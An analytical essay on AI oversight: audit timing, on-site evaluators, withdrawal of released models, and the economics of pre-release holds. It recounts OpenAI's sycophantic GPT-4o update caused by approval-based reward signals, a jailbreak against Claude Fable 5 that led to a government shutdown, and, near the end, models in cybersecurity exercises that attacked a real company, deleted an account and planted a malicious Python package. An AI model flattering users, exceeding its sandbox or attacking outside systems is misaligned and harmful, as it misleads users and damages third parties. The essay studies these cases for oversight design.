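Even when the report will come late, a company can also be influenced earlier by knowing that auditors will come. The strength of this influence depends partly on whether the company knows when they will come.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm can spend money on effort, which makes high quality more likely. Quality changes only occasionally, so today's effort may still affect it weeks later. A regulator pays for each inspection, which reveals the firm's current quality to the public. The firm earns more when the public thinks better of it.

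If the regulator announces its inspection dates, the firm has a strong incentive to work hard just before an inspection but little incentive just after one, since most of the benefit will have worn off by the next. To keep the firm working even then, the regulator has to schedule inspections close together, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of each interval. If inspections come at random at a constant average rate, the chance of an inspection is the same every day, no matter when the last one was. The incentive stays constant, so the regulator can manage with fewer inspections.

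In the model, quality changes at rate λ, the firm discounts the future at rate r, and effort costs a share k of what a perfect reputation earns. The firm keeps up its effort when the average value of e^(−(r+λ)τ), where τ is the wait until the next inspection, is at least k(r+λ)/λ. For example, if λ is 0.05 a week, k is one half and r is zero, the average must be at least one half. With announced inspections T weeks apart, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when it requires e^(−0.05T) to be at least one half, so the regulator must inspect about every 14 weeks. With random inspections at an average rate of m a week, the average value is m/(m + 0.05), which reaches one half when m is 0.05, or one inspection every 20 weeks on average. Random inspections therefore sustain the same effort with about 30 percent fewer visits.

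Scheduled reviews work better than random ones when the regulator mainly wants information, because a random visit may come so soon after the last one that there is little new to learn. When the regulator also wants inspections to motivate firms, the best policy in the model exempts a firm from inspection for a set period after each visit. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest in a pool for random visits. Varas and colleagues think this fits practice, since restaurants get surprise visits and aircraft get checks after a set number of flight hours.

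When a regulator inspects only to motivate a firm and not to gain information, whether surprise or scheduled inspections cost it less depends on what the firm's effort does. Suppose that failing an inspection ends a project that earns the firm money. If effort mainly prevents disasters, a firm that slacks off expects the project to collapse fairly soon, so it cares little about an inspection months away, and the chance of an early visit keeps it working. If effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough that would complete the project, slacking off prolongs the project and its income. The firm then has more to lose from an inspection at a known later date, and evenly spaced inspections cost the regulator least. An AI company's security and monitoring work mostly prevents disasters, which favors surprise inspections.

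*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a similar result from a field experiment in fish markets. Inspectors policed the sale of hake, some on a predictable schedule and some not, while mystery shoppers checked what vendors actually sold. Where visits were frequent and predictable, vendors learned when to hide their fish, and did so about 3.5 times as often as under any other arrangement.

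An AI company that knows when an audit will happen could tidy its documents or prepare its staff. A surprise audit would make this harder, but it is far more burdensome than a surprise inspection of a market. Charnock and colleagues note that the company may have to vet the evaluators, issue them secure laptops, find staff to answer questions at short notice, or even pause a training run. They also think surprise adds little where the evidence is hard to alter in advance.

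Delayed reports weaken any audit schedule. The model assumes that an inspection reveals the firm's quality at once. If the report comes out A weeks later, the information it gives about the firm's present quality is multiplied by e^(−λA). With the illustrative numbers above, 74 percent remains after six weeks and 7 percent after a year. The firm's reward for good behavior shrinks by the same factor, so once reports take more than 14 weeks, no frequency of visits would make the effort worthwhile. Real regulators can add fines, which the model leaves out, to the loss of reputation. Even so, an overseer with limited money would probably gain more by reporting faster than by making unannounced visits.

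### Auditing the company continuously

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover a whole company and check each part as often as it changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as security and safety culture, once or twice a year, and hold a special review after a release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the model's day-to-day behavior. Each certificate would state the model version, safeguards and form of access it applied to, and would lapse or be downgraded when any of these changed materially.

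There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. If every change counted, a certificate for GPT-6 Sol would have lapsed after three days because of the image fix. If only a new model counted, auditors could miss a company weakening its safeguards between releases.

The proposal also sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they give. Level 1 is a study of one system, usually over a few weeks, in which the auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues regard it as the best of current practice and estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. Level 2 takes at least several months and perhaps $1 million or more. Its auditors read internal documents, interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Level 3 is a relationship of several years in which auditors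 have access to everything, and level 4 adds enough verification to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them. Levels 3 and 4 could each cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that neither level could be reached before 2027, and then only with heavy investment.

At levels 1 and 2, the two within reach, more thorough audits leave less of a model's time in service for their findings to affect. By the lag formula, if a model is in service for 26 weeks, a six-week level 1 audit that starts on release day can affect 77 percent of that time. A 13-week level 2 audit can affect half, and a 26-week one none. Levels 3 and 4 avoid this problem because the auditors are already inside the company when it trains the next model, so the lag is only the time they take to notice a problem and report it.

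Charnock and colleagues propose something close to this that companies could start now. Independent evaluators would be based permanently inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff. They would study how the company monitors its AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models remain aligned during training and use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks and company laptops, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised evaluators access like an employee's. There are precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and federal bank examiners are permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

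Keeping evaluators at the company permanently largely removes the lag for the company, which hears of a fault as soon as they find it. The public would wait longer. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. If evaluators find faults evenly through the quarter, the public waits an average of six and a half weeks to learn of one. It waits 13 weeks to learn of a fault found on the first day, and a company that releases a model every ten weeks will have released another by then. Evaluators who stay for years may also grow close to the people they assess. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified.

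The proposal changes less for the released model itself, because it excludes pre-release tests of the finished model on the grounds that these seldom need anyone on site. The evaluators would mostly examine the company's process, and their findings about a particular model would come from watching it in training and use. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, since findings about process stay useful after a model is replaced, but somebody else would have to test each new model before its release.

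Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party for a yearly process audit, which checks their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. If a developer released a model every ten weeks, each audit would cover about five new models. The audit could establish whether the developer had followed its framework for all five, but it would be too slow to warn anyone about most of them.

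An auditor can be on site without having the power to stop anything. In American meat production, being on site nearly gives federal inspectors that power, because a plant may not slaughter animals for food unless one is present. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and to the government if those fail to act. But even if an evaluator found a dangerous flaw the night before a release and reported it to all of them, the company could still release the model the next morning.

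## Withdrawing a model after its release

Even if the company releases the model that morning, the evaluator's warning could still help if somebody has the power to withdraw the model and uses it before the flaw does much harm. An overseer with this power can act on how the model behaves in ordinary use, which pre-release tests only partly reproduce. In April 2025 OpenAI voluntarily withdrew an update, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

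### From the first complaint to the last user

A withdrawal begins when someone notices a fault. A company that hosts its own model is well placed to notice one, because it can search the model's traffic for signs of misuse and its users will complain.

After a fault is found in a released model, somebody has to decide whether it is bad enough to act on. The evidence in the first days is usually limited, and people are already using the model and paying for it.

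A company can cut access to a model without switching it off. It can change the standing instructions the model receives with every request, add a filter that blocks certain uses, restrict the model to customers it trusts, or go back to an older version. These measures take different amounts of time, and some harm customers much more than others.

The last step is to help the people who depended on the model. A business that built a product on it needs notice, a substitute, and perhaps a refund. This step is easy to neglect because the danger has passed by then.

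### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The report also explains how the company's checks missed the model's sycophancy, its habit of telling users what they want to hear.

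The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

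OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Managers had to weigh the good results against some expert testers' concerns, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

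The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. An update trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test. Only the expert testing did not share this weakness.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed GPT‑4o's system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty version for about four days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

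This withdrawal was easy because the company found the fault itself, with its users' help, and did not need to persuade anyone else. It also still had the old version, and few people could have come to rely on the new one in four days. But restoring the old version did not help a user who had already quit a job or broken with a relative on the model's encouragement.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had told users little about this one.

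### Ninety minutes' notice

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, which is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and the partners used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

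Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

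The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running until it received a formal order.

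The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone, a little over three days after the models' release.

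On paper, the export rule allowed American users to keep their access. But when Amodei called Lutnick that night and pointed out that the rule would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic switched off two models in under five hours, while OpenAI took a day to restore an old one. Turning a model off is quicker than replacing it, but it disrupts customers more.

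### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic thought the flaw minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix any faults in it. The weaknesses that Fable 5 found this way were few, simple and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

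Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the report as an isolated case. An official said the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

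The best argument for the government's side is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so the safeguards are all that stands between the public and the abilities of Mythos. A small gap in them is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's safeguards, because a wider gap might also exist and expose those abilities. Anthropic's comparisons show that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new, but they cannot show what a cleverer technique would have reached. However, thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it by the US and British governments, had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and neither had Amazon's researchers.

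The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry has no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score high on the fourth, since anyone might think of asking a model to fix some code. The overall result would depend on how the scores were combined. Anthropic meant the scheme to guide a company's own response, and a government would still have to decide what score justified a withdrawal.

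### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. It can make rules for all exporters through a public procedure, or it can privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for a particular export. BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) gives Nvidia as an example. The letters often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the letters also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

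Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. He applied them to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

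To reach people inside the United States, the order relied on the concept of a *deemed export*. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague in their Texas office, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada.

A person who uses a model hosted by a company probably receives no technology in this sense, because the weights stay on the company's computers and the user gets only answers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives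 passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that most members thought it had none. The House text appears broad enough to cover AI models, while the Senate's version covers only rented computing infrastructure, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

Commerce had two possible replies. The first is that enough access to a model may amount to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests the second reply, that some answers may themselves be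 controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not single out any kind of answer.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly, since the weights are plainly technology. That part alone would not have affected the public's access, but it would have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

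### Trusted partners, then the public

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The company wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but a US official told Axios that its changes did not satisfy the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. Anthropic then made further fixes, and the heads of the agencies involved approved them one by one.

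The government restored access in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the model, since it could check a list of partners but not the public.

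Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the exact terms are secret and that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

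The technical fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Anthropic passes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had shut down a model whose defenses its own testers rated highly, although the company's summary may leave out some reservations.

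### What the shutdown cost

Most customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which kept working, but for some these were not enough. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Plaintiffs have reason to use strong words, but a small firm can lose a good deal in 19 days if its rivals use other companies' best models.

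The shutdown also cut off people who were making AI or software safer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, lost access while it was evaluating these two. Mythos 5's partners went two weeks without the tool they were using to repair their own systems.

The shutdown renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American AI, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarized by MeriTalk. In the United States, OpenAI at first limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to.

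The government's letters did not require anyone to notify customers. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day withdrawal is too long for the credits that cloud companies offer after an outage, but may be too short to let a customer end the contract. It advises customers to negotiate for notice, lower fees and help in moving to another model if the government withdraws the one they use.

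### Four things the order lacked

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but did not object in principle to a government having the power to stop a release. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing for such a power, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

First, there was no published standard, so developers could not tell which abilities or safeguard weaknesses would bring a similar letter. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a test that many security experts think no current model could meet. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had judged all models by the same measure.

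The government also did not show its evidence. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, and Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of the flaw and had to infer which report the order was based on. Kessler told Congress in July that Commerce had acted on an evaluation of the risks and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026), but he described the evaluation only in general terms. Officials have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but they could give the evidence in confidence to the company and to a judge. By comparison, Chile's comptroller has to explain what is unlawful about a decree when returning it.

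The company said it had 90 minutes. The government had no deadline, and the license requirement was to last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By contrast, when a bidder's protest suspends a US federal contract, GAO must decide within 100 days.

Anthropic could appeal only to the courts. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license, but the application would have gone to the department that had just imposed the requirement. The lack of an independent appeal outside the courts mattered more because the administration and Anthropic were already in litigation over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the export order. Without a standard, evidence or an independent review, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order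 was an honest response to a security warning.

A government facing a real emergency may have to act before it can hold a hearing, and this order took effect about a day after Jassy's call. A government could act that quickly and still be held to account afterward. For example, an emergency withdrawal could lapse after 14 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it. Here, the 14 days would have ended on June 26, the day Lutnick began to let users back in.

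More such letters are likely. Kessler told the House committee that companies know BIS has tools to limit their models if they stay out of the voluntary testing arrangement that Executive Order 14409 set up ten days before the shutdown.

### Why open-weight models cannot be withdrawn

Every step of a withdrawal works less well once a company has published a model's weights. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for jailbreaks, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their own copies. The publisher can release a corrected version, but users can ignore it. A classifier like the one that allowed Fable 5 to come back online would not help either, because it runs alongside the model, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

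Export law offers little help in withdrawing a released model. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, as Andrew Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by withdrawing a model that runs on a company's servers. Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same weaknesses Fable 5 had found for Amazon, and by the end of June Chinese developers were publishing open-weight models that rivaled Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). So an attacker could probably have repeated Amazon's result with a model that no government could switch off. The order could still keep people from using the stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, but only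 until someone published a model with the same abilities.

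## When a stop before release is worth the delay

Withdrawal works well when someone can switch a model off quickly and it has done little lasting harm by then. When either condition fails, an overseer may do better to stop the model before anyone outside the company can use it. The case for a veto has four premises:

1. The model would cause serious harm after its release.
2. Withdrawing it later would not undo the harm.
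3. A review before release would find the fault.
4. The delay would cost less than the harm it prevents.

A veto over the launch cannot prevent harm that comes before the release. If the review cannot find the fault, the veto only postpones the harm by a few weeks and makes everyone wait. The argument for a veto does not require that the harm be impossible to undo, because a harm that takes a year to stop can do as much damage as one that nobody can stop.

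### Lawsuits afterward, rules beforehand

Governments can also control a risky activity by letting injured people sue. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to approve anything. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, found that whether this works better than regulation depends on four things: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

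A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts the argument into mathematics. A company spends x on care, an accident then happens with probability a(x), and the harm is H. Society is best off if the company picks the x that minimizes

x + a(x)·H

A company that faces only lawsuits instead minimizes

x + a(x)·q·min(H, Y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and Y is what the company owns. Suppose the harm is $10 billion, the company owns $2 billion, and victims sue half the time. The company will act as though the harm were $1 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars, a company that had to pay for everything would spend $99 million and bring the chance down to 1 percent. This one would spend about $31 million and leave it at about 3 percent.

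The regulator cannot see how much risk each company poses, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. In Shavell's analysis, regulation works better than liability when companies can avoid paying for much of the harm they cause, or when they are so alike that a single standard fits them. It is often best to use both, with a looser standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires.

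The case for setting rules beforehand fits AI fairly well. The leading companies are rich, but an attack on a country's hospitals or power grid might cost more than any of them owns, and the victims might never learn which model the attackers had used. There are also few such companies, and they build similar products. But a company knows its own model far better than an agency does. Shavell also allows for cases where a regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not, and intelligence agencies may know which weapons hostile groups are trying to build.

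None of this yet justifies a veto. The regulation in Shavell's analysis is a standard of care that a company must meet to operate. An agency could enforce such a standard through inspections without ruling on individual releases, so the reason for stopping a particular model has to come from timing.

### A test for a hold

Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to hold a model for T weeks while it reviews it. The decision depends on six other quantities:

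- p, the chance that the model has a serious fault
- d, the chance that the review finds it
- h, the harm the fault does each week after release
- W, the weeks from release to withdrawal, including the time it takes to notice the fault
- F, the harm that withdrawal cannot undo
- b, the benefit the model brings each week

The hold pays when

p·d·(h·W + F) > b·T

A stop before release is worth the delay when the harm that the review can be expected to prevent exceeds the benefit that users give up by waiting. The estimate of prevented harm assumes that the company repairs any fault the review finds. If the company might release the model anyway once the hold runs out, the overseer needs a veto to be sure of preventing that harm.

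Let p = 0.05, d = 0.6, h = 20, b = 5 and T = 4 weeks, with value measured in any unit, such as millions of dollars. The delay then costs 20. The table shows the result for three kinds of fault.

| Fault | W | F | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly withdrawn, nothing lasting | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 20 | Release |
| Quickly withdrawn, lasting harm | 3 | 1,000 | 31.8 | 20 | Hold |
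| Slowly withdrawn, nothing lasting | 52 | 0 | 31.2 | 20 | Hold |

If a model could be withdrawn quickly and did no lasting harm, a hold would be worthwhile only if the same review took less than about two and a half days. People who defend a veto usually have the second row in mind, where the harm is irreversible, such as an epidemic or the spread of files that nobody can recall. Slow correction alone can also justify a hold. With these numbers, it does so once withdrawal takes more than 33 weeks, and an overseer that relies on year-long audits to find faults takes well over that long.

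The test can also help decide how long a hold should last. If each week of review finds the same share of the remaining faults, and four weeks find 60 percent of all faults, then ten weeks would find 90 percent. In the case with lasting harm, a ten-week hold would prevent 47.6 of expected harm but cause a loss of 50, so the longer review would be worse than no review. The best length is a little under four weeks.

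The test leaves out cases where the review wrongly blocks a safe model, which can change the answer. If the review wrongly flags one safe model in five, and the company needs 12 weeks to show that a flagged model is safe, the expected cost of the hold rises by 11.4, to 31.4. This removes almost all of the gain in both cases that favored holding.

The calculation also leaves out how companies respond. A company that expects a review may test its model more carefully beforehand, or it may test less and let the overseer look for the faults. It leaves out rivals too. If a similar model is already available, both the benefit and the harm of releasing this one are smaller. The inputs are mostly guesses. If the chance of a serious fault is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the harm prevented in the second row falls from 31.8 to 3.2. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster to within a factor of ten,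 so two reasonable overseers could use the same calculation and disagree. An average also treats a small chance of catastrophe the same as frequent minor harms that add up to the same expected total, though many people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe.

### Testing, launch and withdrawal as one decision

The test describes a single review followed by a single decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) treats testing, launch and withdrawal as stages of one problem, in which a regulator keeps learning. The regulator has some degree of confidence that the product is good for society, and news raises or lowers it. Before the launch, news comes from testing the product, which costs money. Afterward it comes free from people using the product, but a bad product harms them while the regulator learns.

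The best policy has three confidence thresholds. During testing, the developer should give up if confidence falls to the lowest threshold, launch if it rises to the highest, and keep testing in between. After launch, the product should stay on sale unless confidence falls to the middle threshold.

A product can therefore be good enough to keep but not good enough to launch. Suppose a product provides 5 a week in benefit if it is good and does 20 a week in harm if it is bad, so that it breaks even when the regulator is 80 percent confident that it is good. If it is already on sale, the regulator should leave it there even at somewhat less than 80 percent, because further use may show that it is good and, in this analysis, a withdrawal is final. A new product at the same level of confidence should stay in testing, where the regulator can learn more without exposing anyone. Under this analysis,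 an AI company could not justify launching a model on the grounds that regulators tolerate an equal risk in the models it already sells. However, withdrawing an AI model is rarely final, as the return of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 showed, so a regulator could reasonably withdraw one sooner than these thresholds imply.

Henry and colleagues then add a company that earns the same each week whether its product is good or bad. With no rules, it would launch at once and never withdraw. They compare three ways to change this:

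- *Liability* charges the company for each week that a bad product is on sale. The government can set the charge so that the company withdraws at the right moment, but the company then earns too little to make testing worthwhile. It gives up on products too soon and launches the rest too early.
- *Withdrawal regulation* lets an authority order the product off the market. It takes less of the company's profit than liability does, and if testing is cheap, it makes the company launch later, because a company that starts with stronger evidence can expect to stay on sale for longer.
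- *Authorization* lets the regulator control both launch and withdrawal, while the company decides how long to go on testing before giving up.

So even without a veto, a credible power of withdrawal can make companies more careful before they launch.

The best mixture of approval and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company keeps most of the benefit, it will spend too long testing poor prospects, and the regulator should combine approval with liability. If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the company will give up too easily, and the regulator should drop liability and approve more readily. Henry and colleagues find roughly this pattern in practice. Regulation relies mostly on lawsuits for ordinary consumer goods and on approval for drugs, with aircraft in between.

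Their analysis assumes that everyone sees the results of the company's tests. They defend this assumption for drugs, whose makers must disclose their trials. AI companies choose much of what they publish about their tests, so an overseer would need a right to see the results before it could apply thresholds like these.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study a regulator that cannot examine a product until it is on the market. The company can spend part of its budget investigating possible harms, but this leaves less for development and makes success less likely. They find that the regulator should be able to ban a product without proof of harm only when the expected harm is very large. They also find that rules that lead the regulator to decide well leave the company with no reason to investigate its own product. If the regulator allows products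 whose harms are unknown, discovering a harm only brings a fine. If it bans them, discovering the harm can save the product, but the best fine then takes all the profit.

A review before release might ease this problem, because a company would need to produce evidence to get permission. Figueroa and colleagues also had in mind products that are hard to change once their harms are known, such as asbestos and tobacco, but a company can often repair a model it hosts within days.

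### Drugs released before the proof

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious illnesses before their benefit is confirmed. The maker need only show an effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumor shrinkage. It must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while patients are already taking the drug, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. In the hold test, b is very high because patients may die waiting, and a hold would last for the years a full trial takes.

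The weak point has been W. In 2022, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original due date. Four approvals had trials five to twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on the 18 drugs whose trials were overdue.

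Some of those drugs probably work, so the $18 billion is not a measure of waste. Two-thirds of the unfinished trials were also still on schedule. But a company whose drug is already selling has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13 percent of all accelerated approvals, and half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, when the program was nearly thirty years old.

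A law Congress passed at the end of 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, links the tighter oversight to this law and to the dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug the FDA approved in 2021.

HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reviewed 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. According to Policy & Medicine (2025), the FDA had approved all three despite concerns among its own reviewers or its outside advisers. Aducanumab and one of the others have since left the market, and the confirmatory trial of the third is late. The review before release had raised the right doubts about these drugs, but a high d is of little use if the people who decide do not act on what the review finds.

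An AI rule modeled on accelerated approval would have to require the follow-up study to be under way by the day of release, and end the permission on a fixed date if the results had not arrived. The study would also have to be much shorter than those for drugs, since companies replace their AI models far sooner than most drugs leave the market.

### Harm that comes before the release

The premise that harm comes only after release has looked weaker since the summer of 2026. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were asked to find secret information on a target machine and told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

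One model failed to break into its fictional target, found a real company with a nearly identical name, and attacked that company instead, downloading user data and deleting an account. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one to get into a security firm's database.

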